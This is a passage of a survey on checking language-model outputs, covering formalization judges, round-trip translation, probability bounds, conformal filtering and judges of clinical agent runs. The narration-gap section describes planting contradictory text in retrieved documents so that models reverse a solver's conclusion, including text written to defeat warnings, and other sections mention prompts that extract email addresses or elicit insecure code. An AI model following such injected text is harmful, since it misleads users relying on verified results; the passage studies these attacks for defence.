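Acar and Goldweber prove that accepting a false check is the only mistake by the judge that matters for safety. If the judge never does this, every formula from the downward search is safe to enforce and every formula from the upward search is safe to rely on. Lean has checked the proof. The result holds even if all the candidates are poor, though the searches may then find nothing useful. A judge that wrongly rejects a check only stops a search early, which leaves an enforced rule stricter than necessary.

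This is a strong premise, though. "False" here means false of a faithful formalization of the rule and its context. Nobody has written that formalization down, so no proof can establish that the judge meets the condition. The method replaces one broad question about meaning with several narrow ones, and only one type of wrong answer to them is dangerous. Whether a given model answers them well enough has to be measured.

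Acar and Goldweber measured how often a model judge wrongly accepts a check, using 20 rules for which an expert had identified the correct formula. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 30 checks. The solver confirmed 22 of them, refuted one and couldn't decide the other seven, which depended on facts stated only in English. One wrong acceptance among the 23 decided checks is about 4%, but with so few checks the true rate could be as high as 19%. The wrong acceptance didn't affect which formula the method chose. The judge voted five times on every check and was unanimous in 86% of them, so it is consistent, though it could be consistently wrong.

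The program also differs from the theorem in that it assumes the strongest candidates are sufficient and starts from them without having the judge check them. If none of them is sufficient, the method can return an unsafe formula even with a perfect judge.

### How often the chosen formula was safe

The tests used 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services, and the model wrote ten candidates for each. For 44 rules, all ten were logically equivalent, so there was no choice to make. For the other 20, an expert deployed configurations that obeyed the rule and others that broke it to see what the rule should permit, then judged the choices.

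Acar and Goldweber compared their method with majority vote and universal self-consistency. Majority vote picks the formula the model wrote most often, counting equivalent versions together. In universal self-consistency, a model reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Acar and Goldweber also tried their method's judge without the graph, asking it about each candidate as a whole and taking the weakest one it approved.

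| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 (10%) | – |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 (25%) | – |
| Same judge, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 (25%) | 6 (30%) |

One rule required every method of a web interface to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidate formulas required logging only if the interface had any methods, and three also required it to have at least one method. Majority vote chose the larger group's formula, which accepted an interface with no methods and no logging. The expert counted that interface as a violation. The graph kept the stricter formula because nothing in the context allowed the weaker one.

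The comparison without the graph suggests that models answer narrow questions better. For three of the 20 rules, the judge approved a weak candidate as sufficient but rejected a stronger one that implied it, which is a contradiction. However, the graph method accepts the strongest candidates without asking the judge, so it can never reject every candidate. Part of its advantage in the last column comes from that assumption rather than from better judgments.

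Finding no unsafe choices in 20 cases means, with 95% confidence, that the rate of unsafe choices is below about 14%. A larger test on 152 more ambiguous statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules, found failures. The same model reviewed the graph's choices and flagged 13, which people then inspected. In three cases the judge had wrongly accepted a weaker formula. In two of these, encryption is on only if a setting reads "ENABLED", but the judge also accepted "enabled", so a configuration could pass with its data unencrypted.

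In the other ten cases, no candidate was sufficient, but the program returned an unsafe one because of its unchecked start. If we count those ten as cases where it should have declined to answer, 149 of the 152 choices were safe (98%). If we count the formulas it returned, 139 were (91%). Both figures are upper limits, since nobody inspected the choices the model didn't flag.

Joining all ten candidates with "and" would also avoid unsafe choices, because the resulting formula is always at least as strict as the graph's choice, but it would block many legitimate configurations. The 18 exact matches are therefore better evidence for the method than the absence of unsafe choices.

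### Translating the formula back into English

Another way to test a formula is to translate it back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use three translations, each by a model that has no memory of the others:

rule in English → formula 1 → new English text → formula 2

A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation changed the meaning. A model reads all four texts to find the first faulty translation, then redoes it and any after it, for up to three rounds.

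The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, they matched for 79% to 86%. This rise overstates how much the formulas improved. When Claude performed every step, more than half of its diagnoses identified the third translation as the faulty step. Redoing that translation changes formula 2, which serves as the check, but not formula 1.

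The two formulas can also match when both are wrong. Suppose the model in the illustration leaves the exception for liver disease out of formula 1. The new English text is then "Adults may take up to 4000 mg of paracetamol a day". The third translation is made from this text, not from the original guideline, so formula 2 lacks the exception too. By contrast, Amazon's checker compares three translations of an answer, each made from the original.

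To see how often this happens, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small, separate language model compare the original rule with the new English text. It classed about 16% of the pairs whose formulas matched as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, such drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules whose formulas didn't match as among those whose formulas did. The small model is unreliable on legal language, so one of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a faulty detail, compared with three of the 11 that failed. That difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Eight of the 11 that failed were faithful, so a mismatch is a reason to recheck the formula rather than proof of an error. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using any of these formulas, even those that pass, in a safety-critical system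 unless an independent expert has reviewed them.

Comparing the new English text directly with the original should catch the missing liver exception, but it can miss subtler faults. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a formula from a reference work on mathematical functions. A model had judged its back-translation faithful, but the formula's assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

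They now combine two checks by language models with two mechanical ones. One mechanical check calculates both sides of an equation at sample points and compares the numbers. The other replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The table compares the four checks combined against GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

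| Test set | Accepted formulas that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | Accepted formulas that were wrong: all checks | Correct formulas rejected: GPT-5.5 | Correct formulas rejected: all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combination accepts fewer wrong formulas but rejects many more correct ones. This tradeoff suits a hospital with a few dozen guidelines, because a person has to review each rejected formula only once. A pharmacist can try the formula on invented patients, including one with liver disease, instead of using the sample points.

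### Rewording, and errors in the answer key

If a model captures the meaning of a sentence, paraphrasing the sentence shouldn't change the result. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested this on two collections of mathematical problems with two older models. With the original wording, 37.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts in Lean compiled. This rose to 45.3% with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini and 47.2% with Claude's own. GPT-4o mini's share fell from 9.7% to 7.3% and 7.0% with the same paraphrases.

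Wording clearly matters, but these numbers are little evidence of whether a formula means what the sentence means. A formula can compile and still be wrong, and the study's other measure only counts how much of the text overlaps with a reference formula. The rewordings also came from the reference formulas rather than the original sentences, which may have made them easier to translate back. A more direct test would be to reword a guideline several times, formalize each version and use a solver to check whether the formulas are equivalent.

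Measuring fidelity requires correct reference formulas, and many are wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two standard test sets by hand. FOLIO, which researchers also used to evaluate the LINC system, consists of short stories with conclusions to prove or refute. The answer key had a wrong formula for 42.5% of 275 FOLIO items and for 42 of 100 MALLS items. GPT-4 had written the MALLS formulas. Many sentences were also ambiguous (17.8% in FOLIO and 51% in MALLS), so a correct formula could differ from the reference.

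Faulty answer keys can make models look worse than they are. With the corrected key, Gemma 4 31B's score on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and to 82.7% on the unambiguous sentences. Lenient judges have the opposite effect. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a translation system had a published accuracy of 97% when language models scored it, but only 67% when a Lean expert did.

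Mathematics has the same problem, although its sentences are far more precise than those in a hospital guideline. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems. Careful human work reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalized and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which people confirmed and fixed before publication. Current models are therefore useful as additional reviewers of formulas that people have written, though nobody can rely on them alone.

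### Putting the solver's result back into words

Even when the formula and the solver's result are both correct, the system still has to report the result to the user, and many systems use a language model to do this. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested whether the answer is still correct after this step.

Researchers generated small logic puzzles with 8 or 10 true-or-false variables and used a solver to determine whether each one had a solution. A separate program confirmed every result by checking the solution or trying all combinations. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters then received each puzzle and its confirmed result. Each model had to restate the result and give the conclusion for the user.

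When the input contained nothing misleading, four of the models always reported the right conclusion, and Llama 3.1 8B got 4 of 240 wrong. Huang and Deng then added text that contradicted the result, either inside the puzzle or in a note beside it. An attacker could plant such text in a document that the system retrieves. With the added text, the models gave the opposite of the correct conclusion in 61% of 480 trials. The rate ranged from 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B.

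| Condition | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misleading text, ordinary prompt | 61% |
| Misleading text, prompt that warns against it | 14% |
| Misleading text written to defeat the warning | 22% or 43%, depending on the text |

In 57% of the failures with the ordinary prompt, the model restated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compares only the restated result with the solver's would miss all of these failures. The warning made failures rarer, but about half of the remaining ones followed the same pattern.

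Larger models may resist better, since Huang and Deng tested none of the leading commercial ones. But when the solver's result determines the conclusion, there is no need to rely on the model, because a few lines of ordinary code can produce the conclusion and no text in the model's input can change it. In the illustration, if the solver finds that an order breaks the guideline, the program should display a fixed sentence such as "This order exceeds the daily limit", with the limit and the dose filled in from the record. A language model can still write an explanation underneath, but it has no guarantee and shouldn't be able to replace the fixed sentence.

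## Bounding the probability of a bad output

The methods described so far for checking prose all rely on a translation or a judge that is sometimes wrong. A developer who can't rule out a bad output still benefits from knowing how probable one is. That probability is useful even where a sound checker exists. In the drug-order illustration, the hospital could use it to estimate how many records its checker will reject, and therefore how much work the pharmacist will have. It also matters because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model without the checker.

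Researchers offer several guarantees of this sort, and they answer different questions.

| Question | Method | What the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is a violation for this one prompt? | add up the model's own probabilities | an interval that certainly contains the true value |
| For what share of prompts is a violation too probable? | test a random sample of prompts | an interval that is right with, say, 95% confidence |
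| How often does an edited answer still contain a false claim? | set a filter using labelled examples | a limit that holds on average |

### What a few samples prove about one prompt

The rule of three uses only the number of trials without a failure, but people who run a model on their own machines can also read off the exact probability of each output it produces. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities in a baseline called rejection sampling. The method draws complete outputs at random and checks each one against a rule. It adds the probability of each new output to one of two totals, one for outputs that obey the rule and one for outputs that break it.

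Suppose a user asks for a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, that lists the files in a folder. The rule forbids commands that delete files. After a few draws, the safe commands have a total probability of 0.448, and the sampler has also found one unsafe command with a probability of 0.07. Then

0.448 ≤ P(safe) ≤ 1 − 0.07 = 0.93

Nothing here is an estimate, so no confidence level is needed. The remaining 0.482 of the probability belongs to outputs that the sampler hasn't drawn, which could all be safe or all be unsafe.

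The method wastes a lot of computation, though. Drawing the same command twice adds nothing, but the model still has to run again for every token.

### How BEAVER explores the tree

BEAVER replaces the random draws with a systematic search. It builds a tree in which each node is a prefix, meaning the beginning of an output, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities on the way to it. The nodes at the current edge of the tree form the frontier. Some are complete outputs that obey the rule, some are complete outputs that break it, and the rest are unresolved. At any moment,

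lower bound = total probability of the complete outputs that obey the rule
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the complete outputs that break it

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved nodes.

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved node. If that node is a complete output, BEAVER checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. In a later version of the paper, Wadhwa and colleagues work through another shell example, where the rule forbids `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) and access to the password file. The first run of the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` 0.05 each, and an empty output 0.03.

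| Step | Node | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1.00 | six branches | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | three branches | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | two branches | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, complete | 0.30 | obeys the rule | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | `ls`, complete | 0.18 | obeys the rule | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 6–9 | `echo`, `rm`, `echo ~`, `rm -rf` | 0.15 to 0.10 | more branches | 0.48 | 1.00 |
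| 10 | `echo ~`, complete | 0.10 | obeys the rule | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | one branch | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, complete | 0.09 | breaks the rule | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The search stops here, after eight runs of the model, because no unresolved node has a probability above the user's tolerance of 0.08. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the interval is correct after every step and never widens, and that no other search of this kind reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs.

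The tolerance applies to each node separately, however, and small nodes add up. In this example they still hold a third of the probability.

### Rules that later text cannot repair

The search in the table used three runs to follow `rm` to the end, although the command was already forbidden after its first token. It could have stopped at that token because the rule is prefix-closed: if an output obeys the rule, so does every prefix of that output. Adding tokens therefore can't repair a prefix that breaks the rule. BEAVER uses this property to reject `rm` and `chmod` immediately, and the upper bound falls to 0.83 after five runs instead of 0.91 after eight.

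In the drug-order example, "the dose is at most 1000 mg" is prefix-closed for whole numbers, because adding digits to a number above 1000 can't bring it back under the limit. "The dose is at least 500 mg" isn't prefix-closed, because 5 violates it but can still be extended to 500, which satisfies it.

Rules about the meaning of prose are often not prefix-closed either. "It is safe to take 10 g at once" is dangerous on its own, but the sentence might continue "according to one website, which is wrong". The first version of BEAVER was designed for prefix-closed rules. The later version evaluates only complete outputs, except where the rule allows it to check prefixes early.

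### How much tighter the bounds are

Wadhwa and colleagues first tested four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: 100 mathematics problems that call for a formula, 100 prompts that try to extract a real person's email address, and 204 unfinished Rust programs with a prompt that encourages insecure code. BEAVER and rejection sampling could each run the model 100 times per prompt. For the last two tasks, the table shows how many prompts each method proved to be risky, meaning that the probability of a violation exceeds 10%.

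| Model | Average gap in mathematics: sampling | Average gap in mathematics: BEAVER | Risky email prompts: sampling | Risky email prompts: BEAVER | Risky code prompts: sampling | Risky code prompts: BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.092 | 0.013 | 15 | 67 | 9 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.348 | 0.044 | 20 | 68 | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.157 | 0.022 | 16 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.122 | 0.019 | 18 | 69 | 0 | 50 |

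The ICLR abstract of *Beaver* summarizes these results as bounds 6 to 8 times tighter and 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases. The first figure matches the mathematics results, and the second roughly matches the email results. The difference was far larger on code because rejection sampling proved almost nothing there.

The later version tests five models on 300 prompts per task with larger budgets, and BEAVER's advantage over sampling varies much more. On email addresses, both methods found practically the same risky prompts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. BEAVER found 1.2 times as many risky prompts as sampling on insecure C and C++ code, and 7.6 times as many on a new task that tries to provoke toxic text.

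The toxicity result makes sampling look weaker than it is. For each toxic output it finds, the sampling baseline counts only the probability of that exact wording. That probability is tiny when there are thousands of possible wordings, so the bounds hardly move. An ordinary confidence interval is based on the share of sampled outputs that are toxic. 2,500 model runs are enough to generate 78 outputs of 32 tokens, and if 59 of them are toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 65% to 85%. Sampling is therefore more than enough to show that such a prompt is risky, and BEAVER adds certainty.

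Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful outputs only. They guide the search with a pattern in the model's internal activations that tends to accompany harmful text. The total probability of the harmful outputs found is a lower bound on the risk, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. If the pattern is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid.

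### What limits the exact bounds

BEAVER needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which hosted services generally don't provide. Its bounds also apply only to the model, prompt and sampling settings used to compute them. Wadhwa and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens. Temperature can matter a great deal. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled outputs for one prompt, they found four harmful outputs at a temperature of 1.0 and none at 0.7. A hospital that uses a lower temperature or a grammar mask would have to recompute the bounds with the resulting probabilities.

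Long outputs are a more basic problem. Even with outputs of at most 32 tokens, the average gap on the toxicity task was 0.21 to 0.39. To prove a violation rate below one in 10,000, BEAVER would have to resolve all but 0.01% of the probability. In these tests it also skipped very improbable tokens to save time, which alone left about 2% of the probability unresolved on the code and toxicity tasks.

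The four-field drug order is a much better case, since nearly all the probability may sit on a handful of records. If the correct record had a probability of 0.990 and a few wrong ones totaled 0.006, the interval for a correct record would be 0.990 to 0.994. The hospital must already know the correct record to compute this interval, so the method works for test notes but not for new ones.

Models that reason before they answer write far too much text to search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of 10 prompts and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed. For one model, 164 of the reasoning texts on the code task contained a draft that passed the security rules, but BEAVER proved the answer risky in 80 of these cases. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added, so reading the reasoning would not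 have revealed the risk.

### From one prompt to a population

A hospital cares about the risk across all its notes. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to a population of prompts by drawing prompts at random, applying BEAVER to each and counting how many it proves risky. A Clopper–Pearson interval, which generalizes the rule of three to tests with failures, then bounds the share of the population that BEAVER would prove risky. For Gemma 3 12B, BEAVER proved 145 of 300 email prompts risky, which puts that share between 43% and 54% with 95% confidence.

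The share of prompts proved risky is only a lower bound on the true share, because some prompts remain undecided. On the code task with Qwen3 30B, BEAVER proved 97 of 300 prompts risky and 57 safe but couldn't decide the other 146, so the true share in that sample could be anywhere from 32% to 81%.

The email prompts combined each of 50 requests with 200 hostile instructions, so the result applies to those 10,000 combinations and not to ordinary use. A hospital would have to sample its own notes to get a bound that applies to them.

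### Filtering an answer claim by claim

A long answer to a patient has too many possible wordings for BEAVER, and no program can decide whether each of them is true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes deleting the doubtful parts of the answer instead. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that a guarantee holds at a chosen rate. The method works even if the model is a black box.

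In conformal factuality, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. Each claim gets a score. The scoring method that worked best has GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim. The program deletes claims that score too low, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text.

To set the threshold, people label the claims in n other answers as true or false. For each of these answers, let r be the highest score of any false claim. Deleting everything that scores r or less would have removed all the errors from that answer. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n values of r, where

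k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of answers that may still contain an error.

Suppose the hospital in the illustration has nine labelled answers, with these values of r:

0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.90

For α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.60. The filter is then applied to a new answer:

| Claim | True? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
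| Adults can take 1 g of paracetamol at a time. | yes | 0.95 | keep |
| The usual limit is 4 g a day. | yes | 0.85 | keep |
| With severe liver disease, the limit is 2 g a day. | yes | 0.55 | delete |
| Cold remedies never contain paracetamol. | no | 0.30 | delete |

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its r is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The probability that r is among the eight smallest is therefore at least 8/10, and when it is, the filter removes every false claim.

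A stricter guarantee requires more labelled answers. For α = 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the filter has to delete everything. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1. An error rate of 1% requires 99 labelled answers and one in a million requires 999,999, the same obstacle as in ordinary testing.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of three tasks. On short biographies, the filter raised the share of answers without any false claim from about 25% to 80%, but removed about half the claims. On questions typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount and the filter removed only about 10% of the claims.

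Later methods provide different guarantees under similar names. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. A 10% limit could be met even if every answer contained ten claims, one of which was false. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims for a set of answers that includes at least one correct answer, which is little help to a nurse who can't tell which answer is correct.

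### When the new cases are different

The symmetry argument fails if the new answers differ systematically from the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this by setting the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 examples and applying it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. The share of answers without errors could fall below the promised level, most severely in mathematics. A hospital that switches to a new model version would therefore need new labelled answers.

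In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee only when enough were added, and the filter then removed every claim from many more answers.

Even without any such change, the guarantee is an average over the thresholds that different sets of labelled answers could produce, whereas a hospital labels one set and keeps the resulting threshold. With 50 labelled answers and a target of 90%, about one hospital in 20 would get a threshold that leaves fewer than 83% of its answers free of errors. Labelling more answers reduces this risk.

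The labels also need to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their examples by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowdworkers. Chen and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 nano for most of their labelling, after comparing its labels with human ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also allows a language model trained to compare texts to determine whether the reference supports a claim. The guarantee is then about that model's labels, which may differ from a pharmacist's.

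### An average can hide a dangerous group

Suppose that 90% of patients' questions are about common drugs and 10% are about rare ones. If the filtered answers are free of errors 95% of the time for common drugs and 45% of the time for rare ones, the average is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

and the filter keeps its 90% promise. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in biographies, where filtered answers were substantially less reliable for people about whom the model had probably seen little text.

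No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without strong assumptions about the data. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee the error rate within groups the user defines beforehand, such as medical specialties. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also proves a guarantee for each group. Groups that were not defined beforehand have no such guarantee. If a hospital sets a separate threshold for each of 20 groups, guaranteeing a 1% error rate requires at least 99 labelled answers per group, or 1,980 in total.

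Cherian and colleagues also let the promised rate vary from one answer to the next. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% promise removed nearly the whole answer, while lowering it to 63% preserved nearly all of it. Readers who see the lower rate know how reliable the answer is, but the text may contain an error up to 37% of the time, which is far too often for medical advice. The researchers also found a way to keep more claims without lowering the rate. By learning how best to combine four scoring methods, they increased the share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39% on average.

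### What remains after deletion

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose the filter empties 40 of every 100 answers, and 90 of the 100, including the empty ones, are free of errors. Then only 50 of the other 60 answers (83%) are free of errors. Amazon's 99% soundness figure had the same weakness. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers are not empty, how many of those are free of errors, and how many still contain enough information to answer the question.

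The problem is worse for drug orders, because a record with its dose removed is no longer an order. The hospital could treat the whole record as one claim, which the filter either accepts or sends to the pharmacist. With α = 0.01, on average at most one note in 100 would lead to a wrong record that the filter accepts. But if the filter accepts only one record in ten, up to a tenth of the accepted records could be wrong.

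Deletion can also make an answer misleading. In the paracetamol example above, both remaining claims are true, but the filter has removed the claim that the limit is lower for people with severe liver disease. A patient with that condition would read only that the usual limit is 4 g a day. The guarantee doesn't cover such omissions.

In a chain of reasoning, deleting a step can leave the next one without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier research, "coherent factuality", which records which claims depend on which and keeps a claim only together with the steps that support it. This remedy assumes that the true dependencies are known. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours complete answers whose claims score well, rather than deleting claims from an answer. Its answers were more useful than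 filtered ones, especially when the claims depended on each other.

Neither approach would reliably restore the warning about liver disease. The usual limit of 4 g doesn't depend logically on the exception, so a filter that preserves supporting steps could still remove the exception. If the exception scores poorly, a method that favours high-scoring answers may choose one that omits it.

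## What cannot be verified in free text

Even without a filter that deletes true warnings, the model can leave one out. Suppose the hospital in the drug-order illustration has the model write an instruction for the patient: "Take 1 g of paracetamol every 6 hours." A program can confirm that the dose and interval match the clinician's note. But many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and a patient who takes one too can exceed the 4 g daily limit. Neither the instruction nor the note mentions cold remedies, so comparing them won't reveal the missing warning.

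### Where a comparison with the source fails

A program can check that an instruction contains a particular warning if somebody has listed it. But nobody has a complete list of what every patient needs to know, so the program can't check for warnings that nobody thought to list.

Vague terms cause a different problem. "Call a doctor if the pain gets much worse" has no exact boundary between "worse" and "much worse". When a rule has several precise readings, its author can choose one, but here any precise threshold would have to be invented. The hospital could write "if the pain reaches 7 out of 10" instead, and a program could check that number, but the patient would still have to decide what counts as a 7.

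Sometimes the fact needed to verify a statement isn't in any trusted source. "You can take another 1 g now" is safe only if the patient has taken no more than 3 g in the past 24 hours, and no hospital record shows what people take at home. Asking the patient might help, but improving the checker would not.

A question can also contain a false premise. Suppose a patient asks, "My co-codamol has no paracetamol in it, so can I take paracetamol too?" Co-codamol is a mixture of codeine and paracetamol. The answer "Yes, you can take paracetamol with a medicine that doesn't contain it" is true in general but dangerous for this patient. A checker could catch the mistake with a drug table, but only if it tests the question's premise as well as the answer.

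Finally, a reader can misunderstand a correct sentence. In Spanish, "once" means eleven, so a Spanish speaker with little English could misread "take once a day" as "take eleven a day". The hospital can find such problems by asking patients to count out the tablets they would take, but not by comparing the sentence with the note.

### What the automatic checks measure

Within these limits, a program can estimate how well a text agrees with its source, for example by using embeddings, an entailment classifier or a language model as a judge.

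An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, scores an answer by its distance from the closest source passage:

distance = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between the answer and any passage)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. "Take 1 g every 6 hours" and "take 1 g every 4 hours" share nearly all their words, so they would probably get very similar lists, although the second allows 6 g a day instead of 4 g.

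An entailment classifier takes a passage and a sentence, and gives a probability that the sentence follows from the passage. It learns this from pairs that people have labelled. For a longer answer, Sinha finds the passage that best supports each sentence, then scores the answer by its least supported sentence:

risk = 1 − min over sentences (max over passages P(passage entails sentence))

A probability of 0.97 means that the classifier scored the pair as similar to pairs that people labelled "follows", not that 97% of such sentences are true.

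A model judge reads the source and the text and returns a verdict or a score. Unlike a similarity score, it can work through a calculation or an exception.

Sinha combined embedding distance, entailment and word overlap into one check, and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should catch 95% of wrong answers. The table compares this check with two others.

| Check | Wrong answers in the test | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
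|---|---|---|---|
| Three scores combined | taken from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| Three scores combined | plausible errors written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| Two entailment classifiers | plausible errors written by ChatGPT | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | plausible errors written by ChatGPT | 67.0% | 7% |

In the test on ChatGPT's errors, the combined check flagged every correct answer and missed some wrong ones, so flagging everything would have worked better. The conformal guarantee still held because it applied only to catching wrong answers. The average score was 0.33 for wrong answers and 0.30 for correct ones, and the scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two groups.

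These are old models, and newer ones probably perform better. But a high score doesn't prove that a text is correct, because nothing in how these checks work or are trained prevents a wrong text from getting one. The hospital can use the scores to decide which texts to review first. To know how often high-scoring texts are wrong, it has to measure the error rate on its own texts.

### What model judges miss in clinical work

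Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured this for AI agents that look up test results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped blood test. Six open models then judged every run. The table gives their results when the prompt asked them to examine each step. The second column covers errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, and shows how much more often the models flagged a faulty run than its correct original.

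| What the judge saw | Extra flags due to the error | Correct runs flagged | Most dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% | 21% |
| Also the agent's commands | 46 points | 39% | 0% |
| Also the record system's replies | 81 points | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 6% | 6% |

The first row reflects a logical limit. If an agent skips a blood test but writes the same final answer as it would have after running the test, a judge that sees only the answer can't tell the unsafe run from the safe one. The source evidence affected false alarms the most. The agent's own reasoning didn't help overall and lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points.

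The last column covers only 12 errors, which fixed rules rather than clinicians had classed as most dangerous. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, was the only judge to miss overdoses. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. That figure may overstate their performance, because most of the planted errors were kinds that such rules can test, such as a wrong patient or dose.

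LLM judges do worse when the source contains few hard facts. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which studied replies from mental-health chatbots, GPT models missed 90.7% of the invented content. The reasoning model o3 found every omission, but only 18.6% of the omissions it flagged were real.

### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

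Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They took notes of medical consultations that they had checked against the transcripts, and made 293 copies with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. Eight judge designs, all using the same model, scored each note against its transcript.

The researchers then tested how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The judges reached 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. In practice, a judge sees only one note. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

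The judge has more trouble detecting omissions than false statements, probably because an omission leaves no statement in the note to compare with the transcript. Rewording the prompt or averaging eight scores hardly helped. It worked better to have a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then look for each fact in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
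|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

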